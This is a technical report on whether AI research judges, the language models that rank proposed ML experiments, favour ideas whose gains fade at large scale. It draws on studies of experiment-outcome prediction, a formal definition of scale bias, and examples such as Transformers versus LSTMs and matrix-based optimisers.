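# Testing AI research judges for bias toward ideas that only work at small scale

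## Research judges and the small experiments they learn from

A research judge is a model, usually a large language model, that scores or ranks ideas for improving AI systems before anyone tests them. Each idea is a concrete change to how engineers build, train or use a model, such as a different optimiser or a new mixture of training text, which they compare with a stated baseline. Laboratories want such judges because of research agents, which are AI systems that propose experiments, write the code and run it. An agent can propose a plausible idea in seconds, but testing it means training or evaluating a model, often for hours or days on expensive chips, so laboratories have to choose which ideas to test.

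In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that asking a language model to score sixteen candidate ideas cost about $6.30. Running just one of them typically took 42.3 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and cost roughly $127, so running all sixteen would cost about $2,000. The ideas are also not reliable enough to run without checking them first. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked three language models for changes that would improve a working program. Changes suggested by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 improved it 88% of the time, compared with only 52% for the Chinese model Kimi K3.

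A judge learns what works from past results, most of which come from small, cheap runs. It may therefore come to prefer ideas whose benefit disappears in large models. We call this fault scale bias.

### Sizes, losses and scores

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A standard approximation is 6 × parameters × tokens, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the model's prediction and about four more to work out the correction. The online essay *scaling laws as governance clocks* gives 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. By this approximation, training it took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

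Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is one bit; if it gave one eighth, the loss is three bits. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses text. A raw model has finished only the first stage of training and has not yet been trained with reinforcement learning to write code or solve science problems. Bits per byte is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, so researchers can use it to compare models that split text into tokens differently.

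A scaling law is a curve that describes how loss falls as models grow. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues found in 2020 that loss follows a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent that the same essay gives as about 0.076. A model with ten times the parameters therefore has about 84% of the loss, as long as data and training time do not run short. Researchers often convert an improvement in loss into a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much computation the baseline needs to match the result obtained with the idea. With a multiplier of 2, the idea achieves the same result with half the computation. The multiplier can change as models grow, because an idea can change the curve's shape as well as shift it. It may then rise, or fall to 1 (no gain) or below (harm).

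Two measures of a judge's skill recur in the literature. Spearman's rank correlation compares the judge's ordering of n ideas with the true one. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an idea's two ranks. It is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for guessing and −1 for a complete reversal. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the better idea, and guessing gets 50%. A judge that orders five ideas correctly except for swapping the best two has a rank correlation of 0.9 and a pairwise accuracy of 90% (nine of ten pairs), even though it puts the wrong idea first.

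### Training taste by prediction

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued for training judges on experimental results in a reply to *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an online comment about research taste. The comment defines taste as the skills that determine how much a researcher learns per experiment. The best human researchers may have ten times as much taste as very good ones, though their brains and experience are nearly the same, and the commenter infers that taste can improve well beyond the human level.

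In reply, Greenblatt describes how an AI might develop very good research taste. Developers would train it to predict the results of experiments. It would then run the experiments it expects to be most informative, judging this partly from its predictions, and skip those whose results are nearly certain. An AI could practise on tens of thousands of experiments, "both small and large", and get fairly clean feedback from each, which humans cannot easily do. Greenblatt says that very good taste may be somewhat tricky to train, and has no strong view on how much it would speed up progress.

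The argument depends on the words "and large". Small experiments are easy to produce by the thousand, but there are very few large training runs in the world. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, considered regulatory thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations and forecast between 103 and 306 models above such a threshold by the end of 2028. To measure what one idea is worth at large scale, someone has to train a large model with it and another without it. Even these runs are not the kind of experiment Greenblatt needs, because a developer paying for a frontier run has every reason to include all the promising changes at once. Outsiders also see little of the results. Kaplan remarks that laboratories rarely share even their loss curves.

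Small experiments also leave out some kinds of ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes innovations that require training large models to develop from those that take few operations but a lot of hardware, such as better ways to spread work over many chips. A collection of small single-chip runs will contain neither kind.

### Records from models of 100 to 190 million parameters

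In October 2026, Wang and colleagues, a team from Amazon and several universities, published the most thorough test so far of whether experimental records improve a judge. Other groups have trained judges on outcomes from published papers, but this team ran its own experiments. It collected 2,653 records from nine research environments, which used 171,862 H100 GPU-hours. Each environment has a starting recipe, its data, a budget and a test. Each record contains one change to the code or settings and the resulting gain over the starting recipe. The judge was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The team put the records in its prompt without retraining it, described a change it had not seen, and asked what median gain it expected.

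Giving the model records from the same environment raised its mean rank correlation on unseen changes from 0.506 to 0.774 across five environments. The model also beat two standard statistical predictors given the same records, nearest neighbours and ridge regression. More surprisingly, when the team tried thirteen language models on one pretraining environment, the weakest with records (0.64) outperformed the strongest without them (0.62). Without records, increasing Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest raised its correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648.

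The second test is closer to the problem of scale because the judge had to predict results in an environment from which it had no records. It received 244 records from four pretraining environments and predicted the gains from 71 changes in a fifth. Mean rank correlation rose from 0.628 to 0.729.

| Target environment | Parameters (millions) | H100-hours per run | Rank correlation without records | With records from the other four |
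|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M | 100 | 18 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OLMo3-190M | 190 | 42 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 | 153 | 117 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Marin | 153 | 92 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Nanochat | 149 | 20 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The confidence intervals exclude zero improvement for three of the five targets, all except Marin and OLMo3-190M. The records helped more with ranking the ideas than with predicting the size of their gains. The average error in predicted gain fell only from 0.0131 to 0.0122 bits per byte. For comparison, retraining an unchanged recipe from a different random start shifts its score by about 0.003 to 0.006.

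The better ordering did lead to better choices. When the judge picked three ideas out of sixteen, records from other environments cut the gap between the best idea available and the best idea picked by 52%. In a longer simulation on OLMo3-100M, with eight rounds and 24 picks in all, the judge's final best gain was 15.8% higher when it started with records from the same environment than when it started with none, and 11.6% higher when it started with records from the other environments.

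One case in the study shows how records of past experiments can mislead. Nanochat's starting recipe already uses an optimiser called Muon. Most changes of this type had helped in the other environments, so the nearest-neighbour predictor forecast that a Muon variant would improve Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte. The variant made it worse by 0.036. Opus 5, given a description of the recipe but no records, predicted that it would be worse by 0.035, presumably because it could see from the description that Muon was already in use. The nearest-neighbour method had applied a true result to a setting where it didn't hold, and a judge could make the same mistake about a larger model. It is much less clear what in a description of a larger model would help a judge predict that a gain will shrink.

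The study cannot settle that, because its pretraining models are all about the same size. The five in the table and a sixth, a diffusion language model, have roughly 100 to 190 million parameters. The collection includes larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, but only for post-training and inference tasks, and the 0.774 average combines those tasks with the pretraining ones. Wang and colleagues never use records from small models to predict what an idea will do in a large one.

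### How far away the frontier is

The GPU-hours in the table allow a rough estimate of the distance. An H100 might sustain around 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training. At that rate, the pretraining runs, which averaged 18 to 117 GPU-hours depending on the environment, each used roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ to 1 × 10²⁰ operations.

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The forum user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that the count includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, and a commenter there guesses that the very largest Claude models exceeded 10²⁶. If we take 10²⁶ as a round number for a frontier run, a judge with only records of the small runs would have to extrapolate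 by a factor of a million or slightly more.

As compute grows, the relevant measure of progress changes too. The pretraining records measure gains in bits per byte, which at the frontier no longer fully reflect what developers want. According to Kaplan, as relayed by IT之家, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of a broad capability index. Reinforcement learning can raise a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss, so even a perfect forecast of loss at 10²⁶ operations would miss part of an idea's value.

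### Judges that run pilot experiments

Human researchers who doubt an idea often try it on something small first. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, gave an AI judge the option to do the same. The team, mostly at Meta, had found language models unreliable at forecasting scores, so their judge only picks the better of two candidates. The judge works inside a research agent that improves a program step by step. At each step, the agent writes fifteen variants, the judge compares them in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner.

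They tested this on twenty machine-learning tasks, giving each attempt 24 hours on a single chip. On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, the agent averaged 0.684 when it picked variants at random, 0.711 with a judge that only read the plans and code, and 0.729 with a judge that could also run pilot experiments of up to five minutes. Running every variant and keeping the one with the best validation score would have given 0.748, if the extra time didn't count toward the limit.

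In a separate test on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier agent runs, single models that only read the candidates chose correctly in 65% to 67% of pairs. A judge that ran pilot experiments reached 78.5% with five minutes of experiments, 82.8% with thirty minutes, and 84.0% with four hours. Most of the judge's advantage therefore came from the first five minutes.

The pilots' accuracy varied with how they shrank the experiment. Most used part of the data, fewer passes over it or smaller batches. Those that kept the full data predicted the outcome more reliably than those that subsampled it. Accuracy dropped sharply when a pilot removed the learning-rate schedule or simplified the data augmentation, because the candidates often owed their success to those parts. The analysis relies on keyword searches through code that the judge itself wrote, so it shows only association. Still, it is some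 of the most direct evidence that a scaled-down version of an experiment can mislead a judge about the full one, even when the full one fits on a single chip.

Foster and colleagues also acknowledge a flaw in their labels. They counted a program as the better of a pair if it, or any program the agent later derived from it, reached the higher test score. They intended this to reward long-term potential over quick gains. But the agent that produced the data always built on whichever program scored highest at the time, so programs that started strongly got more descendants and more chances at a high score, while slow starters dropped out early. The labels therefore favour early success, and the team bases its main claims on the full agent runs instead.

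The damage in this study is probably small, because the team used the labels to tune and compare judges whose weights never changed. A laboratory that trained a judge on its own project history would have a bigger problem. Its researchers would also have used their large runs to test ideas that did well in small ones, so the history would contain few ideas that did poorly at small scale but well at large scale.

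### Predicting how large a gain will be

Ranks and pairwise choices don't show the size of a gain, which a laboratory needs to know before it pays for a large run. Bansal and colleagues asked models to predict that size directly. They first had language models propose 288 ideas for eight old data-science competitions. Half the ideas were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. They ran each idea once, with a fifteen-minute limit. Five current models then predicted the new score from the old code, the idea and the exact edit.

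The best of the five judges, Claude Opus 5.5, reached an R² of 0.49, where R² is the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common. Kimi K3 came last with 0.13. All five predicted the direction of an idea's effect better than its size, correctly predicting whether it would help or hurt in 69% to 82% of cases. Skill varied widely by task. GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, had an R² of 0.81 on one competition and 0.02 on another.

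Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimates how much ideas change the score. When an idea moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average and Kimi K3 about 0.5. The figures are sound, but "underestimates" can mislead, because a forecaster with incomplete information should hedge towards the average. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the slope of its predictions against outcomes equals R². For Opus 5.5 the slope is 0.61, above its R² of 0.49. Regressing outcomes on predictions instead gives a slope of 0.49 divided by 0.61, so each extra unit of predicted gain brought only about 0.8 units of real gain. For the other four models the figure is roughly 0.6 to 0.7. The models therefore predict too little for the ideas that turn out best, but a laboratory that picked ideas by their predicted gain would on average get less than predicted.

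That disappointment has nothing to do with scale, since the predictions and the outcomes concern the same fifteen-minute runs. But it makes scale bias harder to detect, because if the ideas a judge rates highest do worse than predicted in a large model, some of the shortfall would have appeared in a small one as well.

None of the three studies could have detected a judge's preference for ideas that only work at small scale. Suppose two judges have learned from the records of Wang and colleagues, and one has also somehow learned which gains fade as models grow. If asked about another run at 150 million parameters, both should predict the full small-scale gain and earn the same rank correlation. Their predictions would differ only for large models, and only on ideas whose value changes with model size. A laboratory with thousands of small results and a handful of large ones would need a way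 to find out which of the two judges it had.

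## What it means for a judge to favour small-scale ideas

A laboratory has to say exactly how these two judges differ before it can tell them apart. Suppose the gain from an idea has two parts, c, which carries over from small models to large ones, and u, the small-scale-only benefit, which does not. The small-scale gain is then S = c + u, and the large-scale gain, at the scale where the laboratory means to use the idea, is L = c.

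Suppose idea A has c = 2 and u = 0, and idea B has c = 1 and u = 3. B beats A by 4 to 2 in the small experiment, but A beats B by 2 to 1 in the large one. Two ideas whose order reverses between small and large scale are called a discordant pair. On any other pair, a judge that predicts S perfectly also picks the right idea for a large model.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives S and L a more formal meaning. A training recipe is everything a developer controls, including the architecture, the data and the settings. For a given recipe, the effect of a change is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. S is the effect on the small recipe and L is the effect on the large one. Anyone who treats a small result as a fact about a large model assumes that S and L are equal. König and colleagues point out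 that no number of small experiments can confirm this assumption, so confirming it requires training larger models.

### What small results teach a judge

Several groups have built judges to predict measured results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) has judges predict which of two ideas works better on a set of benchmarks. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains a judge on past outcomes of this kind. That judge picks the better idea in 71.35% of pairs, compared with 61.10% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The right answer in such a task is whatever the experiment showed, so if the experiments were small, the judge is rewarded for predicting S.

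Suppose a judge can infer c and u from an idea's description and makes its prediction from a weighted sum of the two. The right weights for c and u are 1 and 1 when predicting S, but 1 and 0 when predicting L. Training on small results therefore teaches the judge to weight u as heavily as c. More small results won't correct this, because those weights are already right for predicting S. The mistake appears only when the judge uses the same weights to answer a question about a large model.

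### Errors that no judge could avoid

A judge can rank B above A without being at fault. Suppose it knows only S for each idea. If c and u are independent, have zero means and follow the same distribution, then by symmetry each accounts for half of S on average, so the best prediction of L is S/2. The judge therefore predicts 1 for A and 2 for B. This order is wrong, but no judge with the same information could do better on average.

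The fraction changes with the spread of the two parts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies language models trained against an imperfect measure of quality, derives it for a measure that equals the true value plus independent noise. With normal distributions and zero means, the best prediction is S × Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(u)). If u has three times the variance of c, the judge should predict S/4. (Equal variances alone do not guarantee S/2. They make it the best straight-line prediction, but the best prediction of any kind may be a curve.)

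Companies that run online experiments use the same method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes estimating a change's long-run effect with an "autosurrogate", which is the change's short-run effect, possibly multiplied by a conversion factor. Using a single positive factor for all changes brings the forecasts closer to zero but never reorders them. A judge that sees only S and shrinks it correctly will rank ideas in the same order as S.

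But that conclusion depends on the shape of the distributions. Suppose c is normal with a standard deviation of 1, while u is 0 for 95% of ideas and 10 for the other 5%. An idea with S = 3 almost certainly has c = 3. An idea with S = 8 almost certainly has c = −2, because a c of 8 is far rarer than a u of 10. The idea with the better small-scale result is therefore almost certainly the worse one, and a judge given the distributions could infer this from S alone.

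El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a more general result about measures that equal a goal plus an independent discrepancy. With normal distributions, the correlation between measure and goal weakens among the top scores, but very slowly. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation among the top scores can turn negative. They suggest that in such cases even an overall correlation of 0.99 would not justify selecting a smaller share than roughly the top 14%. Finding out whether u has such a tail among real research ideas takes large runs.

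### Errors that a better judge would avoid

Usually a judge sees more than S. It may also have the idea's description, the code, details of both recipes and records of related ideas. Suppose B belongs to a family of changes that lost about three quarters of their gain in larger models, and A to a family that kept all of it. A judge with those records can predict gains of 1 for B and 2 for A in larger models. If it still ranks B first, it has made an avoidable error.

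Let ĉ and û be the best estimates of c and u that anyone could make from the evidence the judge has. Under a strict definition, a judge has scale bias if, when asked about large-scale value, it gives higher scores to ideas with higher û among ideas with the same ĉ. The remaining errors come from the gap between ĉ and c, which nobody could have closed with that evidence. The same wrong ranking can therefore count as bias if the judge has the records and as bad luck if it lacks them.

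Breaking down the results of the small experiment can also provide evidence. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) gives an example from subscription services. A change strongly increases use among subscribers who were unlikely to leave and slightly decreases it among those who were likely to. Total use rises, but more people cancel. Anyone who sees only total use will approve the change, because the reason to doubt it shows up only in the results for each group. A research judge might likewise learn more from a small model's gain on each type of text, for instance, than from its average gain.

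The error is avoidable in practice only to the extent that someone can build a better judge. Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *AutoLLMResearch* that this is possible. They trained a small language model to choose settings for expensive experiments after learning from cheaper ones. They gave the model the size and best settings of each smaller run, and it had to reason about how the best settings change as runs grow.

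In one test, Guo and colleagues kept only misleading low-compute experiments, those whose best setting was the worst one in the high-compute experiments. They scored each method by its regret, which is 0 for the best setting and 1 for the worst. An earlier method, NAP, which learns a statistical pattern from past tuning runs, had a regret of about 0.43. The language model also did worse than usual, but recovered quickly once the training data included some experiments that were not misleading. With the normal training data, the language model's regret was about 0.02, compared with about 0.08 for NAP.

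So experience with runs of several sizes can remove some of the error that comes from copying small-scale winners. The test covered settings such as the learning rate, not new research ideas. The steps in size were also modest, and the experiments that used the most compute went up to 7 billion parameters or 20 billion tokens.

### Benefits that appear only in large models

Some ideas may have no effect on a small model but help a large one. We can include them by adding a third part, v, for benefit that appears only at large scale, so that L = c + v while S is still c + u. Idea C, for example, has c = 0, u = 0 and v = 3.

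| Idea | c | u | v | Small-scale gain S | Large-scale gain L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A judge that predicts S perfectly ranks these ideas B, A, C. The correct order for a large model is C, A, B, so the two rankings have a rank correlation of −1. The judge gives v no weight because v never affected any result it learned from. Ignoring v is a different fault from scale bias, and fixing one may not fix the other, since a judge could learn to discount u completely and still overlook C.

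König and colleagues note that an ability that emerges only above some size cannot, by definition, be studied in smaller models. An idea that improves such an ability will have S near zero, however carefully a laboratory measures it. A judge that understood why the ability emerges might still recognise the idea's value from its description.

Overlooking v also does damage that is harder to notice. A laboratory that tries B in a large model loses the cost of the run but learns that B disappoints. Nobody runs C, so there is no record of the mistake.

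Running an experiment at each size gives two numbers, S and L, which are not enough to determine the three parts c, u and v. If c rises by 1 while u and v both fall by 1, S and L stay the same. The table therefore uses the convention that c is the smaller of S and L. At least one of u and v is then zero for every idea, and both are zero for an idea with equal gains at both sizes, such as A.

### Noise, optimism, disappointment and flawed metrics

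Random noise is the easiest of these to confuse with u. Scores vary slightly between random starts, so the measured gain is c + u + e, where e is chance. Averaging over repeated runs shrinks e toward zero but leaves u unchanged. Suppose c, u and e are independent and normal, with equal variances. After one run, the best prediction of L is a third of the measured gain. After very many runs, it is half of the average gain, and more runs will not raise that fraction. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) makes the same distinction for online experiments, separating the correlation between the true short-term and long-term effects from the noise in measuring the short-term effect.

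Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some of their judges' apparent errors may come from noise in the results. They acknowledge that they do not know how well a perfect predictor could have done.

A judge can be too optimistic in general without favouring small-scale ideas. If it adds 5 to every forecast, every idea looks better than it is, but the order stays the same. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a related kind of optimism in *SoundnessBench*. They took 1,099 research proposals from conference submissions, removed the results and asked twelve language models whether the planned experiments were sound. A sound experiment can test its hypothesis properly, even if the idea turns out not to work. On average, the models approved 91.8% of the proposals that reviewers had rated highly for soundness, but also 74.0% of those rated poorly.

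When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject by default, approval rates fell to 36.2% for highly rated proposals and 19.9% for poorly rated ones. The gap between the two rates narrowed from 17.8 to 16.3 percentage points, so on average the stricter instruction did not make the models better at telling the two groups apart. One model, GPT-5.4, rejected everything. An overly optimistic judge wastes money if a laboratory runs every idea above a fixed score, but its optimism does not favour B over A. The optimism becomes scale bias only if it is greater for ideas with more u.

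Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, which the forum page *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

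In the earlier case where c, u and e have equal variances, a winning idea that showed a gain of 3 will show on average a gain of 2 when the small experiment is repeated and 1 in the large run. The gain falls by 1 because of chance and by another 1 because of scale. A judge that forecast 1 for the large run made no mistake. A laboratory that wants to check a judge should therefore compare L with the judge's forecast of L, not with the small-scale gain.

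Smith and Winkler show that Bayesian methods can correct the disappointment by shrinking each estimate towards what is typical. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in designing goal-directed agents, agrees that this sort of error seems the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes!"). It describes as more worrying the cases where the relation between a measure and a goal changes sharply as a system grows, often with little warning. Correcting for e is easy because repeated small runs show how large it is, but correcting for u requires knowing how often gains fade, which only large runs can show.

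Flaws in the metric can mislead a judge even when scale has no effect. Suppose an idea adds text resembling the benchmark's questions to the training data. The score may rise equally in small and large models, giving u = 0, without making either model more useful. König and colleagues would call this a problem of construct validity (whether the score measures what matters), whereas scale bias concerns external validity (whether the effect carries over to another recipe). A laboratory mixes the two problems when it measures S as an improvement in pretraining loss and L as an improvement in a finished model's benchmark score. To isolate scale, it has to measure the same thing at both sizes.

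### Hard cases for the definition

A regulariser is a penalty or restriction that stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely. One idea that Bansal and colleagues tested made such a penalty ten times stronger in a program that identifies dog breeds. According to the proposal, each breed had relatively few labelled photographs. GPT-6 Astra had suggested the change as one that would worsen the score, and Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a drop of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

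A single run cannot prove that scarce data explains that gain, but if it does, the gain would probably shrink in a program with plenty of photographs. A judge that is told how much data each program has could predict this, so failing to discount the gain would be scale bias. But a large model can also be short of data, if it has to train on the same text many times, and then the benefit should be counted in c. A judge that has no information about the target's data cannot tell which case applies, so its error is unavoidable.

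An idea that only repairs a badly tuned baseline is harder to classify. Suppose the baseline's learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, is much too low, and a new optimiser takes larger steps. The optimiser shows a gain in the small model that vanishes in a large run with a well-chosen learning rate. The arithmetic counts this lost gain as u, but the gain would also have vanished in the small model if someone had tuned the baseline first, and it would survive in a large run with the same poor setting. The loss therefore comes from the faulty comparison rather than the change in scale. Such cases are better counted separately, or avoided by retuning the small baseline before measuring S. A judge may still be to blame for missing the problem, since Ho and colleagues list improper baselines among the flaws that a reader can spot in a proposal.

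Now suppose a laboratory wants a small model to run on a phone, and asks the judge which idea will help it. L is the gain at the scale of intended use, which here is small, so all of u counts and B is worth 4. The judge is right to prefer B, and a judge that distrusted every small-scale gain would wrongly choose A. A preference for B is therefore evidence of scale bias only if it stays just as strong when the question is about a larger model.

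The value of some ideas may depend on the amount of data per parameter rather than on model size. A model with 150 million parameters trained on 3 billion tokens sees 20 tokens per parameter, and so does a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion. If only the ratio matters, the full gain carries over between these two models. It may not carry over between two models of the same size if they are trained on different amounts of data. König and colleagues describe the common practice of saving money by keeping the number of parameters the same and cutting the number of tokens. A model trained that way for a tenth of the usual time sees a tenth of the data per parameter, so an idea that helps it may not help in the full run.

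That lost benefit is u in the definition. The judge can calculate the ratio from two numbers in the recipes, so it has scale bias if it ignores the lost benefit. To correct this, it should trust a gain from a tiny model with the right ratio more than one from a full-sized model with the wrong ratio, which is different from trusting small models less in general.

### Whether scale is one dimension

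The last case suggests that no single number can measure scale. Training compute is the usual choice, but a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens uses the same compute as one with 10 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. The smaller model sees a hundred times as much data per parameter, so an idea could easily help one and not the other.

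Guo and colleagues describe a case in which two dimensions of scale affect the best learning rate in opposite ways. They asked their language model to choose a learning rate for a model with 536 million parameters and 20 billion training tokens. Before learning from smaller runs, it reasoned that more tokens call for a higher rate, ignored the number of parameters and chose the highest rate available, 0.0055. Afterwards, it reasoned that more parameters call for a lower rate and more tokens for a slightly higher one. It chose 0.00195, and the result improved by 0.67%. This is a single example, but it shows why the value of an idea like "raise the learning rate" at larger scale depends on which dimension grows.

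Batch size, the amount of data a model processes before each update, often grows as well, because large clusters of chips work more efficiently on large batches. A large batch averages out much of the randomness in an update, so an idea that works by reducing this randomness should lose value as batches grow, even if the model stays the same size. Small experiments tend to change several dimensions of scale at once. The pilot runs that Foster and colleagues analysed often cut the data, the number of passes over it and the batch size together, so one cannot tell from a misleading pilot which cut caused the problem.

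Later training stages are even harder to place on a scale, because the small experiment may not include them. An idea that only improves reinforcement learning would have no effect in an experiment that stops after pretraining, so its whole benefit would be v. Conversely, an improvement in pretraining might fade if reinforcement learning would have taught the model the same thing anyway.

u and v therefore belong to a pair of recipes, the one that supplied the evidence and the one the laboratory is asking about. A judge can be biased along one dimension and sound along another. A judge that assumes the best learning rates for small runs are also best for large ones will overrate high learning rates when the number of parameters grows and underrate them when the number of tokens grows. An audit that recorded only compute could average the two errors and find no bias.

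## Ideas whose value changed as models grew

An audit needs real ideas that gained or lost value with scale. Researchers usually look for them by measuring an idea's compute multiplier at several sizes. Suppose the baseline's loss, measured above the lowest level any model could reach, falls with training compute C as a·C^(−α), and with the idea it falls as b·C^(−β). The baseline then needs (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α) compute to match a run that uses the idea and C compute, so the multiplier is (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1). The multiplier is the same at every size if α and β are equal, keeps growing if β is larger, and shrinks, eventually below 1, if β is smaller.

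A small difference between the exponents can have a large effect when compute increases greatly. With α = 0.050, an idea whose multiplier is 2 in a small run has a multiplier of about 8 after a millionfold increase in compute if β is 0.055, and about 0.5 if β is 0.045. After a tenfold increase, the multipliers are about 2.5 and 1.6 respectively. A laboratory whose small runs span a factor of ten in compute could easily mistake that difference for noise.

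### Gains that grew

The clearest example in the literature of a gain that grows with model size is the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. The Transformer is the architecture behind most current language models, and the LSTM is an older network that reads text one token at a time while keeping a running memory. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both at sizes from about 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They adjusted the learning rate as the models grew, subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from every loss and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

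The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the loss down to 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The team extrapolated the curves to the compute budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and got a multiplier of about 77. For the budgets of 2023, around 10²² operations, the extrapolated gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers was 352-fold.

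The last two figures depend on curves fitted to models with fewer than 30 million parameters. The team also warns that there is very little literature on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Still, the growth from 7.9 to 29 lies within the range the team measured.

A label taken from the smaller runs would correctly show that the Transformer improves on the LSTM, but it would understate the improvement at larger scale by enough to change how ideas rank. Suppose a rival change to the LSTM had a multiplier of 10 at both loss levels. It would beat the Transformer at the first level and lose to it at the second. A judge trained on results from the first level would learn to rank the rival above the Transformer.

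Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested seemed to help equally at all sizes. They built a "retro" Transformer by undoing four later improvements (to the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule), and its loss fell with scale at nearly the same rate as the modern version's. For such changes, a small experiment gives a fair label. But the team scaled models with all four changes undone together, so a gain that grew with scale could have offset one that shrank. They infer from the combined result that each change alone has a negligible effect on the scaling exponent.

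They also compared Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, with SGD, which uses one step size for all of them, and found that Adam's advantage did not clearly depend on scale. But Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD on batches of more than 128 examples. Large training runs use far larger batches, so Adam's advantage may be a constant multiplier only in conditions where SGD works at all.

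Their experiments show another problem with labels. Multiplying the gains they measured for each change separately gives a total of 21.7 times over the LSTM, but the changes together gave only 7.9 times, so some of the gains overlap. An idea tested alone against an old baseline may therefore add less to a large model that already includes several other improvements, even if its effect does not depend on size.

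An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay and colleagues, 2022), compared ten designs, including the standard Transformer, a variant that reuses the same layer repeatedly and one built from convolutions. The best design at one size was not always the best at another. In this report's terms, some of the designs formed discordant pairs, so a judge trained only on results from the smallest models would have learned the wrong order for those pairs at larger sizes.

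Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse than the baseline in small models but better in large ones. In their comparison of LSTMs and Transformers, the Transformer was already ahead at the smallest scale reported, so it is not an example of this.

### Gains that shrank

The best-documented gains that shrink as models grow come from optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to a model's parameters. AdamW, the usual choice, is a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. It rescales each parameter's update separately. Matrix-based optimisers such as Muon and SOAP treat a layer's weights as a grid and account for how the updates to different weights are related. Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix, factorises it as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of each direction, and replaces it with approximately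 UVᵀ. This makes the step about the same size in every direction, including those in which the gradient was weak.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026), Wen, Hall and colleagues compared AdamW with ten rivals. They trained models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data (about 20 tokens per parameter). For models with up to 520 million parameters, they varied one setting at a time until no change helped noticeably. They measured each rival's speedup by how many more tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

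The advantage of matrix-based optimisers fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, they brought no improvement on benchmarks. With eight times the Chinchilla data, AdamW averaged 67.15 and Muon 66.98. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would have a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, nearly six times the size of the largest model the team trained.

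If the decline is real, records from 0.1-billion-parameter models overstate the large-scale value of these optimisers. The size of the overstatement also depends on whether the larger run uses a bigger model or more data, because the speedup increased with the amount of data when model size was fixed. Muon was the best choice at one to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but SOAP and another matrix-based optimiser, Kron, overtook it at eight times. A record that gives only the compute used would not show these opposite effects of model size and data.

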